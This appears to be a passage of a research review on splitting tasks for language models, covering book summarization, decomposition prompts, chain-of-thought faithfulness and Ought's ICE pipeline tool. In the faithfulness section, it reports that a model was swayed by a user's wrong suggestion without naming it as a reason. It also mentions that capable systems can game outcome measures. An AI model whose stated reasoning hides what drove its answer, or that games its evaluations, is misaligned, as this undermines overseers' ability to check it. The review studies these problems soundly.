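Adding quoted passages to the summaries helps, but replacing the summaries with passages makes the results worse. A quoted passage tends to describe one event at length, so fewer events fit into the input, and the final summaries dwell on casual dialogue and scenery. Allowing four times as much text per merging step helped the smaller model only a little.

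Two other automatic metrics, which compare a summary with the source text, generally favoured the passage-only versions. Someone who used only these metrics would have picked a worse method, because a summary built from quotations will agree with the book even if it covers the wrong parts.

The hand check covers one novel, so the rise from 59.1% to 72.7% is only suggestive. The single-pass baseline is also weak because the novels averaged about 133,000 tokens and the model could take in 128,000, so Ou and Lapata had to truncate many of them.

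Other researchers have compared splitting methods with each other. In *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025), a pipeline that first rewrites dialogue as description scored up to 30% higher than earlier results on a measure of similarity to reference summaries. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could answer questions about 30 books from summaries alone. Hierarchical merging did slightly better than updating one running summary from start to finish. On longer books, retrieving relevant passages did about as well as merging. The study didn't test summarizing a book in a single pass either.

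### Reading the whole book at once

Most current models can take in an entire novel, so the comparison that was impossible in 2021 is now easy to run. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, ran it on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. They describe the quality of a pipeline's answer, as a fraction of the ideal score, by the product

ρ(system) = ρ(task) × ρ(aggregation) × ρ(model).

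The first factor, ρ(task), is the share of the ideal score reachable from perfect notes on each chunk. The second falls when the composition step handles good notes badly, and the third falls when the workers' notes contain errors. If perfect notes preserve only half of what matters, ρ(task) is 0.5, and better models cannot raise the score above half the ideal. A single pass loses nothing to splitting, but its accuracy drops as the input grows, so splitting scores higher when that drop is larger than the loss from splitting.

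In the experiments, splitting generally beat a single pass by the same model on summarization, question answering and tasks such as finding the second-smallest number in a long list. It failed when the model had to name a masked character in a dialogue script, because the clues were spread across the script and made sense only together. The number task shows how good instructions can help. If each worker reports only the smallest number in its chunk, the answer is lost whenever the two smallest are in the same chunk, so a planning model told the workers to report two. That fix follows from the definition of the task, but no definition specifies which remarks in a dialogue, or which uses of "happiness", a worker must report.

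These results are weaker evidence about current models. Xu and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and scored the summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary. They also couldn't measure the three factors directly, so they inferred them from how scores changed with chunk size. *ChunkRank* (2026) found that chunking neither improved accuracy nor reduced cost on question answering when the whole document fitted into one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, though its documents were much shorter than books.

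A model that can process a whole novel at once may still summarize it unevenly. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 novels in a single pass. They matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes and compared the pattern with plot summaries from Wikipedia. With the full text, the models skipped 27% of chapters on average, not far from the 22% skipped in the Wikipedia summaries. The models slightly favoured the end of the book, and larger models did so more. Their average sentence described a point 57% of the way through, against 54% for the human summaries. Labelers in 2021, by contrast, had complained that the summary tree favoured the beginning. The method measures which parts of a book a summary covers, not whether the summary is accurate.

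Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. Model judges usually rated the summaries from the full text more complete, but for *Ulysses* they mostly preferred the ones from memory. The judges were given only the two summaries, so they could have counted an invented episode as extra detail. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Hicke and colleagues ran a summary tree on the same books, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

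Models that read a whole book in a single pass seem to be weakest on fine detail and interpretation. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models whole novels and tested them on 814 queries. The models missed specific facts more often than central themes, and did worse on analytical queries about deeper meaning than on queries about the plot. This is some of the most relevant evidence for philosophical texts, but its relevance is limited. Each query concerned a passage of only about 4,000 tokens, so the queries didn't test whether models notice a term changing its meaning between chapters. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

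In *Narrative World Model* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, correctly answered all 176 questions that required combining several pieces of a story when it received only the relevant chapters. These chapters were known in advance. The model did far worse when it received every chapter up to that point, a median of about 80,000 tokens. It did no better than with a short selection retrieved by a memory system, which led to 18 wrong answers. So leaving out irrelevant text can help even when the whole text fits in the model's context.

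When small details matter, the hard part is finding the relevant passages. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) tested a small model on questions about long novels. The model answered 46.15% correctly from the most recent stretch of text, 51.28% from a compressed version of the whole book, and 53.85% when it could follow links in a graph of the evidence. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) comes closer to testing the faint themes that worried Wu and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote its questions about 14 works of fiction, and 209 of them concern small details that play a larger role elsewhere in the book. Across the whole set, the passages needed for an answer typically span about half the book.

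## Prompts that turn one question into several (2022–2023)

OpenAI needed thousands of human demonstrations and comparisons to train its book summarizer. By 2022, researchers could get a model to split questions without training it for the task, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that a call receives. This made pipelines easy to try, and Ought was then building a tool for them. People tested them mostly on short questions with answer keys.

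In an early test, EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)). When the examples in the prompt showed only final answers, GPT-3 got 15% of the simplest expressions right. When the examples showed every intermediate step, it got 66%. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 2% and 17%. Padding the question with blank tokens to the same length didn't help, so more computation alone did not explain the gain. One wrong step often made the final answer wrong.

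EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice word problems. With worked solutions in the prompt, GPT-3 scored about 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions left out the hard part, working out from the story what to calculate.

### Three ways to ask about a roller coaster

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster built by Mack Rides, a German company, so answering the question requires knowing both the manufacturer and its country. Three methods from 2022 would handle it differently.

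In least-to-most prompting, the first call lists the simpler questions that need answers. Here there is only one, "Which company manufactured Lost Gravity?" The program asks it in a new call, adds the reply "Mack Rides" to the prompt, and then asks the original question. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022), the prompt for each call includes the earlier subquestions and answers. The model writes the whole list before it has any answers, so it can't revise the list if an answer is surprising.

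Self-ask, introduced by Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, has the model generate follow-up questions and their answers as one continuous text, in a single pass. To find which country the manufacturer of Lost Gravity is from, the model first writes that follow-up questions are needed. It then generates the question of which company manufactured Lost Gravity, with the answer "Mack Rides", and the question of which country Mack Rides is from, with the answer "Germany", which it gives as its final answer. Self-ask becomes a pipeline if a program interrupts the model after each follow-up question and inserts an answer from a search engine.

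Decomposed prompting uses separate prompts to split a question and to answer its parts. A model call, the decomposer, writes one subquestion at a time and names a "handler" to answer it. The handler can be another model call with its own examples, a further pipeline or an ordinary program. For the Lost Gravity question, the decomposer sends the subquestion about the manufacturer to a handler that searches Wikipedia and reads the results. After receiving "Mack Rides", it asks the same handler which country the company is from. A last handler then receives the original question with all the retrieved passages and answers "Germany".

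Where a company is from and where it built a particular ride are different questions, because a German company can have a factory abroad. The substitution does no harm here. If it did, the last handler could detect the problem, since it receives the original wording.

### Letters, commands and word problems

Zhou and colleagues compared least-to-most prompting with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on the same model, usually code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". The examples in the prompt had two or three words. On lists of four words, least-to-most prompting got 94% right and chain of thought 84%. On lists of 12 words, the figures were 74% and 32%, and using eight examples instead of two raised the chain-of-thought score to 38%. Most least-to-most errors came from joining the letters,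 for example dropping one, rather than from picking the wrong last letter.

The best-known result is on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions. "Look thrice after jump" becomes one jump followed by three looks. On the version where the test sequences are longer than those in the training data, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%. Both methods used the same 14 examples of translated commands, but least-to-most also had eight examples of splitting long commands into short ones. The grammar of the commands determines how to split them, so a few examples can cover nearly every case.

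The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where least-to-most prompting scored 62.4% and chain of thought 60.9%. Least-to-most did better on problems with at least five steps (45.2% against 39.1%) but slightly worse on those with two. Zhou and colleagues also split and solved each problem in a single call here, so the results compare two single-pass methods. The gain was larger on arithmetic questions about short texts from the DROP benchmark, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 82.5% on passages that weren't about football and from 59.6% to 73.4% on those that were. Zhou and colleagues think this is because most of these questions are trivial to split.

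Khot and colleagues tested whether using separate prompts helps beyond giving the model a good procedure. Their task was to join letters from several names, such as the third letter of each, and the model struggled to find letters in the middle of a word. The pipeline therefore had a handler that listed each letter with its position and then picked one. As a control, they wrote the same procedure out as one long chain of thought. The pipeline's accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew, while the chain-of-thought versions got noticeably worse. Each handler's prompt had examples of just one small skill, which apparently taught that skill better than a long example of the whole task.

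The evaluation on questions like the one about Lost Gravity used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks with known answers. The baseline was the same model with passages found by searching for the original question. On two of the benchmarks, the pipeline did better than the baseline with both main models, Codex and Flan-T5-XXL. On the third, HotpotQA, it did better with Flan-T5-XXL, the weaker model, and about the same with Codex.

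Some of the largest gains from these prompts had little to do with splitting the problem. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% when a second model call, rather than a program that looked for the words "answer is", extracted the final answer from a finished chain of thought. The model had often solved the problem but phrased the answer in a way the program missed. A pipeline can therefore outscore a single pass merely because its answers are easier to extract.

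### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues were interested in a particular kind of failure. A model may know that Mack Rides built Lost Gravity and that Mack Rides is German, yet fail to say where Lost Gravity comes from. They defined the compositionality gap as

P(wrong answer to the whole question | right answers to all its subquestions).

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022) found a gap of roughly 40% for GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and general knowledge. A 40% gap means that if a model answers both subquestions correctly for 100 questions, it still gets 40 of the full questions wrong. Larger models knew more of the individual facts, but the gap did not shrink.

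Writing down the intermediate answer narrowed the gap, both in ordinary chain of thought and, with further improvement, in self-ask. Research on model internals suggests why. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier findings that a model often retrieves the linking fact (here, Mack Rides) internally without its later layers using it. Once the model has written "Mack Rides", the name is part of the text available to every later step.

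The effect is clearest with invented facts, which a model can't have seen combined before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained on such facts recalled each one perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. With real facts, success depends heavily on the type of intermediate answer that connects them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the best models combined facts without written steps in 80% of cases where the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% where it was a year.

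Newer models need the written steps less. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) still found a gap in more recent models, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly with no written reasoning, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. To answer one of the questions, a model must name the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). These figures are overall accuracies, so some of the errors may come from missing facts rather than a failure to combine them. The strongest models of late 2026 can sometimes combine four or five facts without written reasoning.

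Subquestions also help partly because someone has already worked out how to divide the question. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that on two-step questions involving several languages, models failed to combine correct subanswers in up to 18% of cases. Giving models subquestions one at a time worked better than telling them to think step by step, but the subquestions came from the benchmark, and a user with a new question would have to work them out first.

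### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

A chain of thought can help a model answer correctly without showing how it reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness matters for oversight because inspecting the steps is of little use if the model would have given the same answer without them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether subquestions make reasoning more faithful. They compared chain of thought with two methods that use subquestions. Chain-of-thought decomposition handles all the subquestions in one call, while factored decomposition uses fresh calls. All three methods used the same model, which had the same base as Claude 1.3, to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks with answer keys. A typical question was whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. Its subquestions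 asked what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is.

They measured faithfulness in several ways. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If the model gives its eventual answer after one step out of five, it probably didn't need the other four. The score rises as fewer truncated answers match the final one, so a higher score means the model relied on more of its reasoning.

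In the corruption test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used another model call to insert a mistake into one step, had the model rewrite everything after that step, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also tested whether a user could sway the model by suggesting a wrong answer. In the samples they read, the model never mentioned the suggestion as a reason for its answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy change after a wrong suggestion |
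|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | – | – | −16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on every measure of faithfulness shown here, but it was about four percentage points less accurate than either single-call method. On elementary science questions, it was also less accurate than answering directly (85.7% against 88.0%). The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them instead of fixing them. At other times, the subanswers supported more than one option.

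The subquestion format and the separate calls seem to have different effects. Most of the rise in sensitivity to mistakes already appears when the model writes subquestions in one call. But with that format, a user's suggestion swayed the model more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought, and only separate calls reduced this influence. With the wrong suggestion in the prompt, factored decomposition was the most accurate method, at 72.6% compared with 64.7% for chain of thought.

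The corruption results may have a flaw. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that such tests can mainly detect where the answer appears in the text, because models follow an explicitly stated answer even when it contradicts their own correct calculation. In the published Scooby Doo example, the chain of thought ends by choosing "No", while the subquestion versions end with the size of the pouch and leave the conclusion to the last call. This difference in format could therefore explain part of the gap between 9.6% and 33.6%.

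A model's reliance on its written steps is useful to someone who checks and corrects them. If nobody does, a mistaken subanswer is more likely to end up in the result.

### Splitting inside one chain of thought

Since late 2024, AI companies have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. These models set subgoals, check intermediate results and go back when something fails, without a separate program controlling these steps. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) treats an ordinary chain of thought as implicit decomposition and least-to-most prompting as explicit decomposition. It warns that when a model splits up a problem, it may skip a necessary subtask or add an irrelevant one.

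Training may mostly teach a model when to use such moves. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of models that had not had reasoning training to encourage steps such as setting a subgoal, using the trained versions to help choose when. If the trained version had learned through reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of its improvement on mathematics benchmarks while changing only about 5–12% of the tokens. The method recovered only 11% of the improvement for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.

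*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit pipelines with a single chain of thought. Its main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, so the results don't show whether a pipeline beats a reasoning model working alone. In the pipeline below, one call plans the subtasks and their dependencies, and further calls carry out the subtasks. Each of these further calls also receives the original question.

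| Task | Chain of thought: score | Tokens | Pipeline: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.5% | 396 | 90.8% | 1,943 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.1% | 890 | 48.0% | 4,330 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2% | 725 | 84.3% | 3,857 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 63.2 | 1,467 | 65.2 | 6,600 |
| Story containing five trivia answers | 49.6% | 591 | 64.3% | 3,432 |
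| Open-ended writing | 8.22 / 10 | 1,157 | 8.53 / 10 | 7,636 |
| Open-ended role-play | 7.74 / 10 | 1,313 | 8.29 / 10 | 10,553 |
| Open-ended reasoning | 8.11 / 10 | 1,038 | 7.46 / 10 | 9,271 |

The pipeline used more than four times as many tokens and was slightly worse at mathematics and programming. Its biggest success was the story task, where the score is the share of trivia answers that appear in the story. The task is therefore verifiable and splits naturally into five independent questions, although Liu and colleagues class it as creative writing.

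The last three rows come from MT-bench, a set of open-ended prompts. Liu and colleagues used 50 prompts across five categories, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the answers. The pipeline's lead in writing is small, and answering directly already scored 8.28. A model judge's preference for one piece of writing or role-play over another is also weak evidence of whether the pipeline would be better at finding a flaw in an argument.

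The model then chose a method for each question and switched to another if its confidence in the result was too low. About 85% of the final answers came from single-call methods. On programming and HotpotQA, this approach performed nearly as well as the best fixed method at about a quarter of the average cost.

In the study, reasoning models used as workers solved more competition problems than ordinary models of the same size when the same model wrote the plans. Making the workers larger helped more than making the planner larger. This suggests that planning was not the main difficulty in these problems.

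Explicit subquestions can still help reasoning models. In *D-CORE* (2026), a small reasoning model used 1,616 tokens on a request involving software tools. When researchers gave it three subtasks instead, it used 799 tokens in total and got the right result. This is a single example, and the researchers say the method does not always work. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model supplied about two subquestions per mathematics problem as hints. The hints improved performance, but a model that received them throughout training came to depend on them and stopped improving.

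### When the written steps matter

Models can settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted small reasoning models after each sentence and asked for an answer. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by 2%. The queries included choosing a software tool, where the answer almost never changed, but even on multiple-choice questions it stayed the same about half the time.

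Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with how hard the task is for the model. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration doesn't explain the pattern, since changing a number had 16 times as much effect in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics. A model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was less likely to follow the altered steps.

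A composition step is in a similar position when it receives a wrong subanswer from another call. On an easy task, the model may ignore the error because it can work out the answer itself. On a hard task, where a pipeline would be most useful, the model is more likely to accept the error.

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model is right. Nobody can calculate that rate for a conceptual question, so we can't use their results to estimate how much a model's written reasoning influences its verdict on Mill's proof. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether such reasoning improves judgments of philosophical objections.

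### What made these questions easy to split

In most of these benchmarks, each subquestion has one right answer and nobody would dispute the list of subquestions. This is sometimes because of how the questions were made. MuSiQue, one of the benchmarks Khot and colleagues used, contains multi-step questions built by joining single-step ones, so a correct decomposition recovers the single-step questions.

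Finding the right split was already harder for school mathematics. Zhou and colleagues report that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once they wrote the decomposition by hand. They think that breaking such a problem into parts one can solve essentially solves it. They also found that examples of splitting word problems did not teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The model needed new examples, even though most people would readily ask when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented.

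The meaning of a word can lead to wrong answers even on a benchmark. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?" The model splits this into a subquestion about each plant, answers yes to both and concludes that both are genera. The correct answer in the benchmark is no. Ajuga is a genus, but "cypress" is a common name for certain trees, and the genus is called *Cupressus*. The subquestions look fine, but the model mistakenly treats the everyday word as the scientific one.

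Here the answer key shows the mistake, and a botanical reference can settle what the word refers to, but no comparable source can settle what "desirable" means in Mill's proof.

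## Ought's tool for building and inspecting pipelines (2022–2023)

Most benchmark questions like these fit on a line or two. Users of Elicit, the research assistant Ought was building, asked about whole scientific papers, which were often too long for a single call to the models of 2022. Ought used pipelines to answer these questions and wrote a tool for finding where a pipeline had gone wrong.

### Supervising steps instead of results

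Ought based Elicit on process supervision, in which people check or reward the steps that lead to an answer, rather than outcome supervision, which is based only on the results. Ought had argued that some results arrive too late to learn from, and that a capable system can game any measure used to judge them.

Splitting a system into parts is not enough to let people supervise its process. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess. One of its networks represents the position, another predicts how a move changes it, and a third predicts who will win and suggests moves. Training adjusts all three networks together to win games, so the second network needn't describe the game in any way a person would recognize, even though the design looks like a sequence of steps a person could follow.

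Archaeologists who date the earliest stone tools, by contrast, have no record to check their answer against. They trust it because they trust the steps that led to it. The tools lay in a layer of sediment whose iron-bearing minerals preserve the polarity of the Earth's magnetic field from when the layer formed. Researchers can test the physics behind each step on other samples, which makes this a favourable case for process supervision, unlike Mill's proof, whose steps have no such independent support.

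Ought worried that pipelines would lose out to outcome-based training. A developer with a working pipeline can almost always raise its score by training all the parts together on the final result, but the parts then no longer mean anything separately. Image recognition and language processing had already moved to this kind of training. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, predicted that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". Ought intended its tool to help pipelines stay competitive.

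Reppert and colleagues also explain why separate calls can be better than a chain of thought. If one call writes the reasoning and a second call answers from it, without other information sufficient to solve the task, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. Factored decomposition, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it, doesn't meet this condition, because the last call also sees the original question.

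### Recording every call

Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) in September 2022. A developer writes the pipeline as ordinary Python functions. While the pipeline runs, ICE records each traced function's inputs and outputs, including the exact prompts and replies, plus any intermediate values the developer wants to keep. This record, called an execution trace, can cover thousands of model calls.

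ICE displays the trace in a browser in three views. A tree lists the function calls in the order they ran and shows which call started which. A table lets the developer sort and filter calls, for instance to compare all calls to the same function. A detail pane shows the inputs, outputs and source code of one call, with colours marking the parts of the prompt that the program filled in.

Suppose a pipeline wrongly reports that a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis had no placebo. The pipeline selects a paragraph from the trial's paper, then answers from it. The developer opens the selection step in the tree and finds a paragraph comparing death rates in the vitamin C and placebo groups. Elsewhere, the paper says the placebo was a 5% dextrose solution. So the selection step missed the best paragraph, and the answering step failed to infer a placebo from the one it received. The developer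 can then use the table to see whether other selections failed in the same way.

The developer has to know what the right paragraph looks like to recognize the wrong one. A trace also contains only the calls the pipeline made, so it doesn't directly reveal a subquestion the designer forgot.

*A Library and Tutorial for Factored Cognition with Language Models* (2022) lists three modes for ICE, in which a person, a person helped by a model, or a model alone answers each call. The same program could therefore run the kind of experiment Ought did with people in 2018, then repeat it with a model.

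### Recipes for questions, debates and checks

The *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a tutorial that came with ICE, teaches programmers to write pipelines, or "recipes", that use models like GPT-3. It shows sample outputs but doesn't measure accuracy.

The recipe for recursive question answering prompts the model for two to five subquestions that make sense on their own. Separate calls answer them in parallel, and a final call answers the original question with those answers as background. A depth setting determines how many further levels of subquestions the recipe generates.

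The example question is what effect creatine, a dietary supplement, has on cognition. The depth-0 answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. The depth-1 answer was that the effect is mixed, and the depth-2 answer was that it is inconclusive. The deeper answers sound more careful, but splitting the question into subquestions may not be the reason. One subquestion, "How does creatine affect cognition?", merely rewords the original, and the depth-1 answer closely resembles the reply to that subquestion, so asking the question twice might have had the same effect.

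Ought's *Recursive amplification*, the chapter on this recipe, leaves fixing two of the recipe's weaknesses as exercises. The workers aren't given the larger question their answers are for, and because they work in parallel, one answer can't influence the next subquestion.

In the debate recipe, alternating model calls generate arguments for and against a proposal, with instructions to win by reason and evidence. The sample debate, about legalizing all drugs, includes the false claim that all drugs have been legal in Portugal since 2001. Portugal decriminalized possession for personal use, but selling drugs remained a crime. The opposing reply discusses the number of addicts without correcting the error, so a judge who knew only the transcript would have no reason to doubt the claim. The tutorial leaves adding a judge as an exercise.

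A third recipe checks reasoning one step at a time. In its example, a school mathematics problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. The benchmark's answer is 6 cookies each. The model gave this answer only a 7% probability of being correct, and 32% when the prompt included a correct four-step solution.

Ought's *Checking reasoning steps* then has a separate call judge each step, assuming that the earlier ones are correct. If sᵢ means that step i is correct, the probability that the whole solution is correct is

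P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × P(s₄ | s₁, s₂, s₃) = 0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 ≈ 0.18.

This doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. The result is still lower than the 32% from judging the solution in one call. Ought asks readers how they could be confident in an answer if neither judging it whole nor judging it step by step gives a high probability. Here the benchmark's answer shows the model is too sceptical. If the same method gave a philosophical argument 18%, it would be unclear whether the argument or the model was at fault.

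The tutorial also includes one clearly conceptual question, "Is transhumanism desirable?" Transhumanism is roughly the view that people should use technology to overcome human limitations. The recipe lets the model choose between a web search, a calculation and written reasoning. The pipeline ran as designed, and the model sensibly chose reasoning, but it avoided the question by answering that each individual must decide.

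### Improving the placebo pipeline

Reppert and colleagues call their method for improving pipelines iterated decomposition. It has five steps:

1. Write the simplest pipeline that could work.
2. Run it on examples for which people have prepared correct answers, known as gold answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Use the traces to find the call responsible for each failure.
5. Improve that call, for example by splitting it further, rewriting its prompt or giving it more context. Then return to step 2.

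Ought first applied this to randomized controlled trials. The pipeline had to determine whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. This information helps readers judge how far to trust the trial. Two hired workers each wrote an answer for every trial, and someone at Ought reviewed both answers and wrote the gold answer, often with substantial changes. The scores below come from papers set aside for testing.

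In the starting pipeline, a small ranking model picked the paragraph it ranked most relevant, and text-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3, answered from it. For 34 of 48 trials, the pipeline was right about whether there was a placebo. In the other 14, it missed a placebo that the trial had used. The selected paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo in ten of these cases and only an incomplete mention in the other four.

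Reppert and colleagues then added two ways of checking whether a trial used a placebo. The first follows how they read such papers themselves. The model identifies the trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments), describes each one, decides whether any looks like a placebo group, and considers whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second asks the model whether each paragraph shows that the trial used a placebo. Code combines these answers, giving priority to any paragraph that says there was no placebo, and then merges the results of the two methods.

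For descriptions, the new pipeline ranked the paragraphs by comparing them in pairs. It then answered from several of the top-ranked paragraphs because the details were often scattered across the paper.

| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 trials) | What was it? (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pipeline | 71% | 25% |
| Single pass with as much of the paper as fits | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |
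| Final pipeline | 98% | 65% |

The traces showed that almost all of the improvement in the first column came from asking about every paragraph. Whenever the steps modelled on expert reading found a likely placebo group, they also concluded that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and returned "unclear". In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, the placebo came in bottles with the same design and labels, and the model still answered that participants could tell. The mistake did no harm because an "unclear" verdict did not override the other method.

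The keyword rule is a few lines of code that look for words such as "open-label" and "placebo". It got only two fewer of the 48 trials right than the final pipeline. Both methods search the whole paper, which seems to matter more here than careful reasoning. The rule fails at descriptions because it copies the first sentence that mentions a placebo.

The advantage over a single pass is clear for detecting placebos but less certain for describing them (p = 0.06, with only 20 trials). The single pass was also at a disadvantage because text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its reply, and many papers were longer. Current models can read the whole paper in one call, so the comparison provides little evidence of how a single pass would do with them.

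### Adherence and questions about language research

In the second case, the pipeline had to identify the trials in a paper, the arms of each trial, and how well participants in each arm adhered to the treatment. Accuracy rose from 40% to 70% for trials, from 55% to 86% for arms, and from 53% to 70% for adherence. Reppert and colleagues again checked the answers against gold answers, but judging adherence was more subjective because describing it often takes a sentence or two.

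The starting score for adherence was worse than it looks. The papers gave information on adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so always answering "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%. The starting pipeline gave that answer for 51 arms where the information existed. In all 51 cases, the selected paragraph didn't contain the information, so the answering step couldn't have found it. When the developers supplied the right passages and left the answering step unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%. This is a useful way to debug a pipeline, though it requires someone who knows which passages are right.

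To improve the selection step, the researchers gave text-davinci-002 each paragraph with the question and measured how likely the model was to reply that the answer wasn't mentioned. The pipeline kept every paragraph for which this reply was unlikely enough. This raised adherence accuracy to 61%. Adding worked examples to the answering prompt to show how much detail to give raised it to 70%. The improved pipeline missed information for 18 arms instead of 51, but it reported adherence for 12 arms where the paper gave none, up from 6.

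In one experiment, Ought tried to fix the loss of context that had misled its judges in 2020. A model call added missing background to each paragraph in square brackets, such as what "it" referred to. Compared with the better selection step alone, this raised accuracy from 55% to 65% on trials but lowered it from 78% to 75% on arms and from 61% to 54% on adherence. Most adherence information already made sense by itself, and the additions were a distraction.

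The third case tested whether the improvements carried over to another field. Reppert and colleagues took 100 questions about language-processing papers from QASPER, a dataset with expert-written answers, and counted a reply as correct if it meant the same as an expert's answer. Accuracy rose from 38% to 55% with the new selection step, and to 69% when they added worked examples. They had developed both techniques on medical papers, so this is good evidence that the techniques generalize to other questions about papers. The second and third cases show that the pipelines improved, but neither included a single pass over the paper for comparison, so they don't show that a pipeline was needed.

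Reppert and colleagues say that their pipelines mostly helped by letting the model use long texts more effectively. In all three cases, the main task was to find specific information in a paper. Evaluating an argument may start with such a search, but it also requires judging whether the premises support the conclusion.

### Debugging without gold answers

The developers had gold answers at every round, and steps 2 to 4 of the loop rely on them. Developers can decide which traces to open by finding the wrong final answers. A pipeline that evaluates philosophical arguments would have no gold answers, so nobody would know which of hundreds of verdicts to investigate. Reppert and colleagues note that without known answers, one can judge a process only by its own logic and consistency.

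Reading traces would still catch some mistakes. Anyone reading the azithromycin trace can see that identical bottles don't reveal who got the placebo. But the developers couldn't have learned from traces that asking about every paragraph would get 98% of the trials right, or that a keyword rule would do almost as well.

One substitute would be to use philosophers' verdicts on a sample of arguments as gold answers. When Ought's two workers disagreed about a placebo, the reviewer could go back to the paper, but rereading Mill's proof would not settle a disagreement about it in the same way. If the developer adopts one philosopher's verdicts, the loop will make the pipeline agree more with that philosopher, but it may not improve the pipeline's judgment.

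Developers could also plant flaws in arguments whose reasoning experts accept, by removing a premise or changing the meaning of a word halfway through, and check whether the pipeline identifies the altered step. This is probably the most useful substitute, since it gives developers an answer key and lets them see which call failed. However, it covers only flaws that people know how to plant, and philosophers often disagree about whether something is a flaw.

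Another test is to reword the argument without changing its meaning and check whether the verdict changes. A change means something is wrong, but the test would miss a mistake the pipeline makes every time, such as always reading "desirable" in the way that makes Mill's proof fail.

### What became of the tool and the forecast

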